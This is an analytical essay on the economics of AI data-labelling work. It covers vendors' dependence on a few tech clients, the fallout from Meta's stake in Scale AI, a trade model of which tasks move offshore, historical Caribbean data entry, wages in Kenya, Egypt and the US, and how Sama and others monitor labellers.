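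Managed platforms recruit, train and check workers themselves, and deliver a finished dataset to the client's specification. That makes them modular suppliers, like the electronics manufacturers that build different brands' products on the same lines. The arrangement depends on good written guidelines. When a task calls for judgement that nobody has managed to write down, as in some legal or medical work, the client and the experts have to talk to each other, and the arrangement becomes relational.

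BPO companies are harder to place. The labellers in Antananarivo who sent questions about canteen dishes to Paris were in a relational arrangement, since the guidelines repeatedly failed to cover cases and both sides had to fill the gaps. But their employer had little power over its client. In the scheme, a supplier is captive because it lacks skills and needs the buyer's help, but a skilled supplier can be just as dependent if it has only one or two buyers. The scheme's three variables do not include the number of buyers, which seems to matter a great deal in data work.

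### Many vendors, few clients

Margarida Silva's map for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, shows 30 or more vendors supplying five technology companies. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those figures add up to 48, so many of the vendors must work for at least two of these three companies. Almost 500 companies worldwide collect or label data for AI, so a client that is unhappy with its suppliers has plenty of others to try.

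Vendors have much less choice. Silva reports that a single client sometimes brings in between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor at the top of that range would lose about 5% of its revenue if it gave its main client a 10% discount, and almost half if it refused and the client left. TELUS Digital, a Canadian vendor, told investors that clients might merge their contracts and push for lower prices. Appen, an Australian vendor, warned that its largest customers can change their spending quickly, and it lost one of them, Google, in 2024.

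This kind of dependence also exists in electronics, where Foxconn has long drawn about half its revenue from Apple. But Foxconn has factories and know-how that Apple would struggle to replace in a year, while data vendors own much less that a client can't find elsewhere. Silva's range comes from a few companies that publish such figures, and smaller private vendors could be more or less dependent.

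The five companies also influence the trade by investing in vendors and connecting them with customers. At least nine data-work companies besides Scale AI have taken investment from one or more of the five. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give their cloud customers access to selected vendors, so a small developer can order human labelling along with computing power. Amazon says it screens the vendors in its marketplace for security, but Silva found no sign that it checks working conditions. A clothing retailer that buys from a factory and also recommends it to other retailers would be in a comparable position.

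### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the best-known data vendors. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its earlier valuation. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) gives the fullest account of how other clients reacted.

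Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue of $870 million, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, it was talking to Scale's competitors. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the contracts would let Google leave quickly. Microsoft was also backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave.

Scale's clients worried that Meta, a rival that now owned nearly half of the company, might learn their secrets. A developer that orders training data often has to hand over private data or an unreleased product, and Scale can tell from the orders what the developer is trying to improve. In Coase's terms, the deal sharply raised the transaction costs of using Scale without changing its price or its workers.

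OpenAI's withdrawal from Scale is weaker evidence of this effect. Its finance chief first said it would keep using Scale, but Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported soon afterwards that the work was ending. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had decided to pull back months before the deal. Google had also been looking for more suppliers for over a year.

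Competitors quickly presented themselves as neutral. The head of Handshake, which has a network of experts and PhD holders, said demand had tripled overnight. Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue, even though Google had invested in Labelbox in 2019 and taken a board seat. Clients evidently tolerate some ownership by a rival, and may object mainly when the stake is large and the vendor's founder goes to work for the investor.

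About a month after the deal, Scale cut 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and ended work with 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that there is no link between Meta's investment and the earnings or opportunities of Scale's online workers. It isn't clear how many clients stayed away. Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) quotes Scale's finance chief as saying that the company was "not captive to Meta" and still worked with all the major labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, also lists OpenAI and Google among the labs served by Scale's frontier data team, which lost dozens of employees in December 2026. Scale has also turned towards building AI applications for companies and governments. According to Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, that business was on course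 to overtake its data work within 18 months.

The deal left the labelling work outside Meta, although buying into a supplier could look like a break with outsourcing. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, as Nguyen (2025) reports in *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. Meta did gain influence, since Wang is both its chief AI officer and Scale's chairman, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). But only Wang and a small number of Scale's employees moved to Meta. The labellers, many of them independent contractors, stayed where they were and have no better claim on Meta's profits than before.

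In older industries, too, customers have owned stakes in their suppliers and moved work away from suppliers that compete with them. Toyota has long owned minority stakes in its main parts suppliers, including Denso. Apple moved production of its iPhone processors from Samsung, a competitor in phones, to the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which promises not to compete with its customers. Scale's case stands out for how quickly clients moved their work, which is possible because a data vendor's clients have no moulds or production lines to move.

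Meta's later decision to use its own engineers for data work is a clearer exception to the pattern. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company set up a 6,500-person unit called Applied AI in 2026 and drafted engineers into it to label data. *The Pulse* (Gergely) estimates that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to this work, which included writing puzzles and coding problems to train and test models. Free Press Journal's *Most people find the work soul-crushing* reports a leaked recording in which Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's engineers were significantly more intelligent than outside contractors.

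That reasoning fits the bottom row of Gereffi and colleagues' scheme, where the work is complex and hard to specify and the buyer has a low opinion of the suppliers. So the scheme can explain why some data work returns to the firm while simpler work stays outside. Secrecy is another reason to hire in-house. Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, told Reuters that many AI labs wanted their own labellers to keep data secure, though Mercor sells recruiting technology to such labs and has an interest in saying so.

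The engineers hated the job. Some called the unit "the gulag", and one employee interrupted a company-wide livestream to insult an executive. They were still Meta employees, so outsourcing can't explain their complaints. Data work is unpleasant partly because of the work itself, and bringing it in-house would not change that, even if it improved pay and security.

### Vendors that are older than modern AI

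Several of today's data vendors were in business long before people were hired to rate chatbots. Their histories are the most direct evidence that AI data work grew out of earlier outsourcing, because the same companies changed what they sold.

| Company | Started | Original business |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperformance | 1978, Paris | Telephone marketing |
| Innodata | 1988, New York area | Data entry and conversion |
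| Appen | 1996, Sydney | Speech and language data |
| TELUS Digital | 2005, Philippines | Call centres |
| TaskUs | 2008, California | Remote assistants in the Philippines |

Of the outsourcing companies that moved into AI data work, Innodata changed its work the least. In the 1990s it turned printed material into electronic text for publishers and database companies, with much of the labour in the Philippines, Sri Lanka and India. Its staff typed, tagged and checked text to a client's rules. Preparing data for AI models uses many of the same skills, and Innodata now sells this service to large technology companies. Companies like Innodata link early offshore data entry, such as American Airlines' ticket-typing office in Barbados, to present-day labelling centres.

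TELUS Digital's AI data business grew out of two older trades, call centres and translation. The company began when the Canadian telephone company TELUS bought into a Philippine call-centre operator, and for years it mainly handled customer service for other companies. At the end of 2020 it agreed to buy the AI division of Lionbridge, a translation company that had built up a large pool of freelance linguists and search-engine raters. The purchase gave it a crowdwork business almost at once. Within a year it had also bought Playment, an Indian start-up that labelled images for self-driving cars.

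Teleperformance grew from telemarketing into one of the world's largest call-centre companies, with several hundred thousand employees, and has added content moderation and data annotation. TaskUs first offered small businesses remote assistants in the Philippines, then handled customer service for fast-growing technology start-ups, and later took on content moderation and AI data work. When it went public in 2021, it presented customer service, content security and AI operations as three lines of one business. Both companies provide AI data work as an extra service to existing clients, using the recruiters, offices and managers the companies already had.

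Appen fits the pattern less well. A linguist, Julie Vonwiller, founded it to supply recordings and language expertise for speech recognition, so it sold training data from the beginning. It later bought two crowdwork companies, Leapforge and Figure Eight. Its history is evidence that the AI supply chain predates the chatbot boom, but not that it developed from call centres or data entry.

The newer vendors built their workforces online, without first running call centres or typing pools. Scale AI started in 2016 with labelling for self-driving cars, and Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting company. They compete for the same clients as TELUS Digital and Innodata. The continuity with older outsourcing is therefore clearest among BPO companies. Among platforms, it came partly from older vendors buying companies that had already assembled crowds of workers.

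## Moving the work abroad, and what stays in rich countries

The vendors that took over data work can hire in almost any country with electricity and an internet connection. Some employ graduates in Nairobi to label images, and others pay American lawyers to write test questions. Low wages abroad explain the first choice but not the second. Trade economists have a simple account of which tasks leave a rich country and which stay. It covers most AI data work but works less well for tasks where the client wants a worker who lives in a particular place.

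### When a task moves

Countries used to trade mostly finished goods, and now they increasingly trade single steps in making them. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2008), in *Trading Tasks*, built a model of this kind of trade. A firm in the model can have each task done at home or abroad. The wage is lower abroad, but the same task takes more labour there, for example because instructions are harder to explain at a distance and mistakes are harder to catch. The firm moves task i abroad when

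β × t(i) × w* < w

Here w is the home wage and w* is the wage of comparable workers abroad. t(i) measures how hard task i is to do at a distance, and β measures how hard offshoring is in general, which falls as communications improve. Their product, βt(i), is the number of foreign hours needed to replace one hour at home, and it is never less than one. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Task | Home wage (w) | Foreign wage (w*) | Foreign hours per home hour (βt) | Cost abroad | Result |
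|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining pedestrians in photographs | $15 | $1.50 | 1.3 | $1.95 | Moves |
| Rating chatbot answers in a local dialect | $15 | $1.50 | 12 | $18 | Stays |
| Physician's test questions on general medicine | $150 | $20 | 2 | $40 | Moves |
| Physician's test questions on US practice | $150 | $20 | 9 | $180 | Stays |

A pedestrian's outline is the same wherever someone draws it, and a few pages of instructions cover most cases. This task would move abroad even if workers there needed nine hours to do what takes one hour at home. The dialect task stays because few people abroad can do it, so the client would pay for many useless ratings to get one good one. If the dialect were Egyptian Arabic, the same reasoning would keep the work in Egypt. Some of the physician's work could move, because a doctor in another country can write good questions about anatomy or diagnosis,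 but that doctor's questions about American prescribing rules would need a lot of research and correction.

So the amount of skill a task needs does not determine where it is done. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg make this point by citing other economists, who have found that tasks move easily when their rules can be written down, and less easily when they depend on personal contact or unspoken knowledge. The firm in the example saves $110 an hour by moving the general medical questions abroad and only about $13 by moving the outlines, so it has a stronger reason to look abroad for doctors than for labellers.

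A modest improvement in communications can also move tasks abroad that had seemed likely to stay. If β fell by 20%, the dialect task would cost $14.40 abroad and the questions on US practice $144, so both would move. This also shows a weakness of the model, because a fall in β lowers the cost of doing every task abroad in the same proportion, even though a better internet connection doesn't teach workers a dialect.

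### Tickets flown to Barbados

The data-entry offices that American companies opened in the Caribbean provide real figures for testing the model. American Airlines sent an average of 1,100 pounds of used tickets a day to Barbados, according to Time's *Have Data, Will Travel*. The airline gathered them in Miami every evening, and several hundred young women in Barbados typed the details into computers. *The Caribbean Basin Initiative* (Dawkins 1988), a study by a State Department official who visited the plants, reports that the data reached the accounting centre in Tulsa, Oklahoma, 30 hours after the tickets arrived on the island.

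Other offices typed up insurance records, magazine subscriptions, sweepstakes entries and, in St Lucia, speeding tickets from the Florida police. Most of the paper went by air. Faxing was too slow, at up to six minutes a page, according to *Off-Shore Office Work*, a chapter of a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

The same chapter cites a firm that paid its typists $9.50 an hour in the United States and about $2.10 in Barbados. The American wage was about 4.5 times the Barbadian one, but the difference in total cost was smaller. Dawkins estimates that data entry in the Eastern Caribbean cost between a third and a half as much as in the United States. If all costs are treated as labour, the two sets of figures imply a βt of between 1.5 and 2.3, so distance and other overheads roughly doubled the cost of each Barbadian hour. This is only an approximation, because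 a plant in Kentucky also needed computers and a building. But βt would have had to exceed 4.5 to keep the work in the United States, so the estimate still shows why it moved.

Low wages also let firms improve quality. Some had two or three people type the same document and checked for differences, on the theory that no two would make the same mistake. Three typists in Barbados together cost $6.30 an hour, less than one in the United States. Data vendors use the same method when they ask several raters to judge one answer.

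| | Data entry in Barbados, 1980s | AI data work now |
|---|---|---|
| **What goes out** | Ticket stubs, claims, forms | Images, recordings, prompts, chatbot answers |
| **How it travels** | By air, as paper | Over the internet |
| **What comes back** | Typed records, by satellite or on tape | Labels, ratings, written answers |
| **Time taken** | About a day for airline tickets | Under a minute for some video clips |
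| **Wage gap** | US wage about 4.5 times the Barbadian | US raters' median about 12 times the Egyptian average |

The wage gap for AI is measured between people doing different tasks on different contracts, so it is less exact than the one for Barbados, but it suggests that clients now hire much poorer workers. Even without adjusting for inflation, a typist in Barbados earned more in 1985 than the average Egyptian platform worker earns now. Sending the files also costs almost nothing, which lowers β.

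The trade was never as large as its promoters hoped. About 4,000 people in the region processed data for foreign clients in 1988, and the US Commerce Department projected another 20,000 jobs by 1990. *Trade unions and Telework* (Bibby, 1996) reports estimates by Dennis Pantin of the University of the West Indies that add up to about 7,300 jobs in the mid-1990s. Most of the workers were women under 30. Few stayed longer than two or three years, since there was little chance of promotion. The union in Barbados said most did not think of themselves as factory workers. *High Tech and High Heels in the Global Economy* (Freeman, 2000), an ethnography of these offices, calls their identity "pink-collar". Egyptian data workers are about as young, but three-quarters are men.

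Bibby also notes that by 1996 French publishers were sending typesetting to Madagascar, Morocco and Mauritius, so the route that French AI companies use today is at least three decades old. Bibby cites a 1994 Guardian report that the World Bank had suggested having people in Africa watch security cameras in American shopping malls. Annotators in Madagascar have since done almost the same work for French supermarkets.

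### Where data workers are now

There is no official count of AI data workers by country. The best map of any continent is in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, by Jessica Pidoux and colleagues, who worked with leaders of the African Content Moderators Union. They used company websites and the union members' experience to identify 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe and two elsewhere. Only ten had active operations in Africa at the time, and the map shows these ten in a total of 43 countries.

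The number of countries is a poor guide to how much AI work is done in each, because a company may have an office in a country and do no labelling there. Clients are also hard to trace, partly because many companies do data work inside a larger outsourcing business. The researchers found usable information about clients for only seven firms. Some companies describe an operation as a call centre, and the same employee may answer customers' questions, moderate posts and label data. This overlap makes the industry hard to measure, but it is good evidence that data work has grown inside the older outsourcing industry.

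The team also surveyed 81 workers, almost all in Kenya. Of those who named an employer, 48 out of 68 had worked for Sama. Most of those who reported their pay earned between $251 and $500 a month, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. At eight hours a day, this comes to roughly $1.40 to $2.80 an hour, and 61% said they worked longer days. Nearly a quarter had contracts of less than three months, almost all at Sama.

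These figures describe content moderation better than they describe AI training. Some 96% of the respondents were moderators, and only about a quarter of all respondents had labelled data. 83% no longer had the job, and the questionnaire was distributed by the union, which has fought several of these companies. The researchers call the survey exploratory. It is useful for understanding work at one large vendor in Nairobi, but it provides very little information about the other 42 countries.

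More than half of the respondents worked only on the employer's premises, although the files could have been sent anywhere. In Egypt, by contrast, people mostly work for platforms from home. *Data Work in Egypt* surveyed workers through paid tasks on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker and collected 639 complete responses. On average, these workers spent 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned $58.76 a month, less than half the minimum wage for a full-time job. Almost half had another job, but three-quarters relied on the platforms to pay their bills.

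One Egyptian worker told the researchers that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. A single claim is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Fairwork's finding that crowdworkers in poorer countries have worse conditions even on the same tasks for the same client. In the model, t cannot explain the difference, because the task is the same and the workers perform equally well. The difference comes from w*, the pay that people will accept, which is lower in poorer countries because workers there have worse alternatives.

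*Hidden Underbelly of the Silicon Valley* (Okinyi, Mathenge and Anwar) calls Kenya and Uganda two of the main hubs of AI data work in Africa. Neither country has the lowest wages on the continent, so something besides low pay must attract vendors.

### Shared language and colonial ties

A common language makes offshoring cheaper. Suppose a vendor can hire English speakers at $1.50 an hour who need 1.3 hours to replace each hour of work (a βt of 1.3), or people with little English at $1 an hour who need 2.2 hours. Each hour of work replaced costs $1.95 with the first group and $2.20 with the second, so the vendor chooses the English speakers. The common language, along with regular flights, helps explain why American companies had their tickets typed in Barbados even though typists in India earned as little as a fifteenth of the American wage.

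Language skills probably matter more for AI data work than they did for data entry, because someone who compares two chatbot answers has to understand both. *Off-Shore Office Work* reports that firms got excellent results from typists who could not read English, since they only had to match each character to a key.

Many of the shared languages, and often the legal systems and school curricula, come from colonial rule. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* says that vendors choose locations partly for labour costs and partly for historical ties, often colonial ones, such as those between France and Madagascar. It describes the result as "digital apartheid", a term it takes from the researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. Africans screen content for users in rich countries, while platforms spend little on moderation for Africans. Other writers prefer "digital colonialism", which the scholar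 Michael Kwet has used for American companies' control of software and networks in poorer countries.

The other view is that this is ordinary capitalism. Companies look for capable people who will work for less, and would do so even if there had never been empires. The African study also gives this view a good deal of support. According to the study, AI vendors are organised like outsourcing companies in other industries and depend on clients in the same way, and the main motive for moving the work is cheap labour.

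The two views overlap, because colonial history is one reason wages are low in some countries and their people speak the client's language. But the views lead to different expectations about where work goes. If old imperial relationships were decisive, former colonies would do most of their work for the countries that ruled them. Madagascar fits this pattern, and so does the Philippines, a former American colony. Barbados and Kenya fit it less well, because Britain ruled both but their main clients have been American. Venezuelans work for platforms that have no historical tie to their country. Chinese companies have opened labelling centres in China's own poorer inland provinces, such as Guizhou.

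On this evidence, the search for cheap labour explains most of where the work goes, and colonial history explains why some routes are cheaper than others. Calling the industry "colonialism" is also a moral criticism of who owns the systems and who benefits from them, which this explanation does not answer. The map complicates that criticism slightly, because a third of the firms on it have their headquarters in Africa, though most of the industry's clients are based elsewhere.

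### One person as an exporter

In the 1980s, exporting data work required a company. An American who had set up two data-entry firms in the Eastern Caribbean told Dawkins that a plant needed 60 to 100 workers to make a profit. It also needed air conditioning, a leased telephone line and, above all, someone in the United States to find customers. Dawkins considered marketing the biggest barrier to growth.

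Online platforms have removed most of these requirements. *The Global Platform Economy* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2019) calls these platforms a new offshoring institution, meaning that they do for individuals what an outsourcing company used to do for its staff. A designer in Nairobi can sell directly to a firm in Boston. The paper calls such people "microproviders" and notes that many live in countries that buyers did not associate with offshoring.

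A foreign client has little way of knowing how good an unknown worker in another country is, and may judge the worker by the country's reputation. Platforms give the client other evidence, such as ratings and a record of past work. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that these platform-generated signals were the most informative kind available. They helped providers in emerging economies more than providers elsewhere because they partly made up for a poor national image, so the quality of institutions in their home countries mattered less.

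These findings apply best to work like software development, copywriting and graphic design, where the client chooses who does the work. On labelling platforms, the client usually sees a batch of finished tasks and the platform decides who may do them, so a good record does not always help a worker get tasks. For a time, one platform capped Venezuelans' share of its projects.

Workers also still depend on institutions in their home country to get paid. One Egyptian said that earnings from Microsoft's platform stayed with Clickworker for 39 days, then went to PayPal, and reached a card from the Egyptian post office only at the start of the next month. Banks had refused to deal with PayPal. Another 120 respondents relied on unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates for payment. Individuals can now export their work without a local firm, but they have to solve the problems that a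 firm's accountant would otherwise handle.

The geographers Mark Graham and Mohammad Amir Anwar described the wider change in 2019 as the beginning of a "planetary labour market". They argue that employers can now look for workers almost anywhere, while workers remain tied to the place where they live. Employers therefore have more choice than workers and can make more use of differences between places.

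Differences in pay and conditions between countries show that data workers are not in a single market, at least not fully. In a single market, competition would tend to bring pay for the same task to a similar level everywhere, but clients and platforms can sort people by country and set different rates. Workers do still compete across borders for the tasks they are allowed to see. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes an account from a worker in Portugal who received emails about new tasks at one in the morning. The tasks were gone by the time the worker woke up.

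### Cheap raters in rich countries

Many people in the United States still do simple data work, although a planetary market should make it hard to earn a living from it in an expensive country. In the 2025 survey by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of only 29 paid hours a week, which works out to $22,620 a year. A quarter of them received public assistance, mostly food aid or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

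Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for this time. A rater with 29 paid hours a week earns $13.59 for each hour at the computer after three hours of unpaid waiting, or $11.76 after eight.

The pattern is similar in Europe. AlgorithmWatch contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50, many of whom worked on Scale AI's platform Outlier. A man in Brighton, in the United Kingdom, started at $15 an hour, just above the minimum wage. Over three months he worked 36 paid hours and spent another 12 on unpaid training, which lowered his pay to $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers estimated that, counting all unpaid time, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States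 and $7 in Germany. These are individual estimates, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk, but they show that a worker in a rich country can end up with pay not far above Kenyan levels.

The American median is about 12 times the Egyptian average, so in the model this work stays in the United States only if βt is above 12. This is plausible for some tasks. A company that wants to know whether a search result suits someone in Ohio needs raters who know what people in Ohio are looking for. For some rating tasks, no number of foreign hours would be enough, because the client is buying the judgement of a local person. A small language can also keep work in a rich country. Metroc, a Finnish company, needed Finnish speakers to label text and hired prisoners in Finland, some of the cheapest labour in the country, at €1.54 an hour.

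Clothing has no close equivalent, since where a shirt is sewn doesn't affect how it fits. Call centres come closer, because some companies kept calls at home when customers disliked foreign accents. This may not explain all the American work, since clients may also keep tasks at home for secrecy or because they already have a vendor there. The survey did not ask them.

The union survey describes a "race to the bottom" in both rich and poor countries. Conditions are similar in both, but a race would mean that competition from abroad is pushing American pay down, and a single survey cannot show a trend. Trade theory does not settle the question either, because Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg show that cheaper offshoring can raise the wages of workers at home whose tasks are moving abroad.

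To see how, suppose that a firm does half of its tasks abroad, and that these take from 1 to 1.5 foreign hours per home hour, spread evenly across that range. The firm moves tasks abroad until moving one more would save nothing, so the home wage must be 1.5 times the foreign wage. The average task abroad takes 1.25 foreign hours per home hour, which costs 83% of the home wage. The firm's total bill for tasks at home and abroad is about 8% lower than if it did them all at home. When β falls, the saving grows and firms that use a lot of this labour expand. In the simplest version of the model, competition among these firms passes the whole gain on to workers at home.

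This is called the productivity effect. Two other effects can outweigh it. Workers who lose their tasks have to find other jobs, and the prices of the goods they help to make may fall. The productivity effect is also very small when little work has moved. Raters in particular have limited reason to be reassured, because the gains go to everyone in the economy with similar skills, while the people who lose rating jobs have the difficulty of finding new ones.

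### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

Work at the expert end of the market pays much more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who train models through companies such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. A few contractors earn as much as $1,000 an hour. An expert paid $150 an hour earns ten times as much as the median American rater.

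High hourly rates can go with modest earnings. In October 2025 Mercor said that more than 30,000 contractors were earning a combined total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is about $50 per contractor per day, or 35 minutes of work, though presumably many of them had no work on a given day. Outlier's general manager told AlgorithmWatch that tens of thousands of people had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the past year. These figures are vague, but the average may be perhaps $10,000 each, which for most professionals is extra income rather than a salary.

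These workers are usually independent contractors. Under Outlier's terms of service, contributors have no promise of work and use their own equipment. They get no paid holidays or parental leave. Bianet calls even the most elite of them expendable. Several have sued Scale AI in California, including a man who says the company promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it.

Rates can also fall suddenly. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid about 5,000 contractors $21 an hour for general rather than expert work, and invited them to join a similar one at $16. The new rate was close to the median in the union survey. Mercor evidently runs a low-paid business alongside its expert one, so a company's reputation for high pay doesn't reliably indicate what most of its contractors earn.

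No serious version of the similarity argument claims that all data work goes abroad, so expert work done in rich countries does not refute the offshoring half of the argument. When an American lawyer writes questions about American law for Mercor, her work is outsourced but not offshored. The outsourcing half is more useful for explaining why her work is insecure.

It is less clear that the work will stay where it is. Law and some kinds of medicine differ from country to country, which gives them a high t, but programming doesn't vary in this way. Bibby found about 330 Indian companies exporting software in 1996, with around 14,000 technical staff. One programmer in Bangalore was already working on a client's computer in Bristol while the client slept. Writing coding problems for an AI model should be no harder to move abroad than writing code.

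If the trade model is right, programmers in India and Eastern Europe should gradually take over much of the coding work that Americans now do for AI vendors, while work on American law stays in the United States. AI developers may be slow to look abroad because they are in a hurry, worry about leaks, or trust degrees from universities they know. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that platforms could lower barriers of the last kind. Comparing where vendors recruit programmers and lawyers over the next few years would test the model well, because both groups are expensive in the United States but only the lawyers' knowledge is tied to the country.

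## Controlling the work from a distance

A client that buys labels from an office in Nairobi, or from strangers online, can't watch the people who make them. If it pays by the hour, workers may spend some of that time idle. If it pays by the label, workers have a reason to rush, and the client has to find the bad labels. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the one who pays (the principal) knows less about the work than the one who does it (the agent). Clothing firms and call centres had to solve it long before AI developers did, and data vendors now use versions of most of those earlier solutions.

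### Piece rates, inspectors and recorded calls

In the nineteenth century, textile manufacturers delivered fabric to people's homes, collected the finished clothes and paid for each piece. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) treats this system as the ancestor of online task work. Under a piece rate, a slow worker costs no more per garment, so the manufacturer doesn't need to watch how hard anyone works. But a piece rate doesn't ensure quality, so the manufacturer also has to inspect the clothes. Clothing brands today usually check a random sample. Under a common international standard, an inspector might take 125 garments from an order of 3,000 and reject the order if eight or more have a serious defect.

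Piece rates are still common in some clothing-producing countries and rare in others. The trade publication Apparel Resources puts the share of garment workers on piece rates at 50% in Vietnam and 1% in Bangladesh. Piece rates also seem to harm workers. Better Work (2018), a factory programme backed by the International Labour Organization, describes a study of around 6,000 garment workers in five countries. Those on partial piece rates were more likely to worry about accidents, verbal abuse and sexual harassment. This is only a correlation, and factories that use piece rates may differ in other ways.

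A call centre has no finished product to inspect, so its managers control the work as it happens. Software gives each agent a new call soon after the last one ends, and the agent follows a script. Woodcock, in *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’* (2016), describes managers who timed the work to the second and recorded every call. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain, who have studied British call centres since the 1990s, wrote that such work creates "an assembly-line in the head", a phrase Woodcock takes up in a 2015 thesis.

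Taylor and Bain argue that managers want agents to take many calls and handle each one well, and that volume usually takes priority when the two conflict. Other researchers have been more hopeful, because they thought customers were too varied for managers to standardise the work fully, which would leave agents some discretion. *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres* (Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues, 2002) compared nine kinds of work in two call centres and concluded that researchers should not treat all call centres as the same, although it also rejected the more hopeful accounts.

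Offshoring tended to make control stricter. Taylor and Bain's chapter in Burgess and Connell's *Developments in the Call Centre Industry* (2006) reports on fieldwork in India in 2003. British companies had mostly kept their complicated calls at home and sent the simplest, most standardised ones abroad. Taylor and Bain call this a form of exported Taylorism, after the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who broke factory jobs into small, timed steps. Their earlier article, *‘India calling to the far away towns’* (2005), concludes that Indian call centres reproduced the British system in exaggerated form.

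Measuring calls did not guarantee good service. Another chapter of the same book reports that Dell moved call-centre work back from India after customers complained that agents could not solve their problems. General Electric brought back calls about household appliances because few of the Indian agents owned such appliances. A client can easily time calls from another continent, but it may not learn that the advice was bad until customers complain.

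### The sequence of checks in data work

Clients and vendors control data work through a series of checks, most of which have an older counterpart.

| Step | How it works | Closest older practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidelines** | The client writes rules for each type of case | Call-centre scripts, clothing patterns |
| **Test items** | Some items have answers the client already knows | Test calls from pretend customers |
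| **Agreement** | Several workers answer the same item | Two typists keying one document |
| **Accuracy target** | The vendor promises a maximum error rate | Tolerated defects in a clothing order |
| **Rejection** | The client refuses to pay, or sends work back | Returned garments, fines |
| **Removal** | The worker loses access to the project | Dismissal |

Test items are cheap, but they can be unfair when there are few of them. Suppose that a project requires 95% accuracy and judges each worker on 20 test items, so that a worker may get only one wrong. Someone whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will pass with a probability of

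0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.74

That worker meets the standard and still fails the test about a quarter of the time. More test items would make the result more reliable, but the client pays for those answers and learns nothing new from them.

Asking several workers the same question works well when they make different mistakes. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but the work costs three times as much. The gain disappears when all three are wrong for the same reason, for instance because none of them has seen the product in the picture.

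Agreement also depends on the question. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Since two people choosing at random would agree half the time, statisticians often correct for chance:

(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The contractors were carefully selected, so the low score is probably due more to the difficulty of ranking chatbot answers than to the contractors themselves.

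Accuracy targets pass from one company to the next. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024), in *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, studied an Indian start-up that helps online shops compare their prices with those of competitors. The start-up promises its customers 95% accuracy, which its software cannot reach alone, so about 20 analysts check and correct the matches. Team leads assign and track the work through a single web tool. The analysts are the start-up's own employees, which suggests that close monitoring does not depend on outsourcing.

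The last two steps differ most between kinds of vendor. On a crowdwork platform, workers whose work is rejected lose the pay for that task, and their approval rate falls, which other clients use to decide who may take their tasks. A BPO company pays its staff wages, so a rejected batch normally costs the company money first. Fieldwork in East Africa shows how a company can pass that cost on to its staff.

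### Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda

In April and May 2023, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited two of Sama's offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, northern Uganda, for *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023). Sama had invited them, and presented itself as an ethical employer that hired people from poor backgrounds. The researchers watched the production floors, read company documents and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama arranged most of these interviews, which could have made them too favourable, so the researchers also spoke to current and former workers without identifying them to the company. Some of those workers had lost their jobs and may have been unusually critical, but both groups described much the same system.

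Software sorted each worker's day into categories, including "productive", "idle" when their hands were off the keyboard, and "out of focus" when they had another website open. Other categories covered training, counselling and bathroom visits. Staff worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with an hour of breaks. Those who missed their daily target sometimes had to stay another hour without pay. If they were still behind at the end of the week, managers might ask them to work an unpaid shift of five or six hours on Saturday.

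One pay slip from Kenya showed basic pay of $173 a month, which is about $0.89 an hour for a 45-hour week. An unpaid five-hour shift every Saturday would lower that to $0.80. So an employee with a monthly salary can end up doing extra work for the same pay, much like a pieceworker whose client rejects some of the work.

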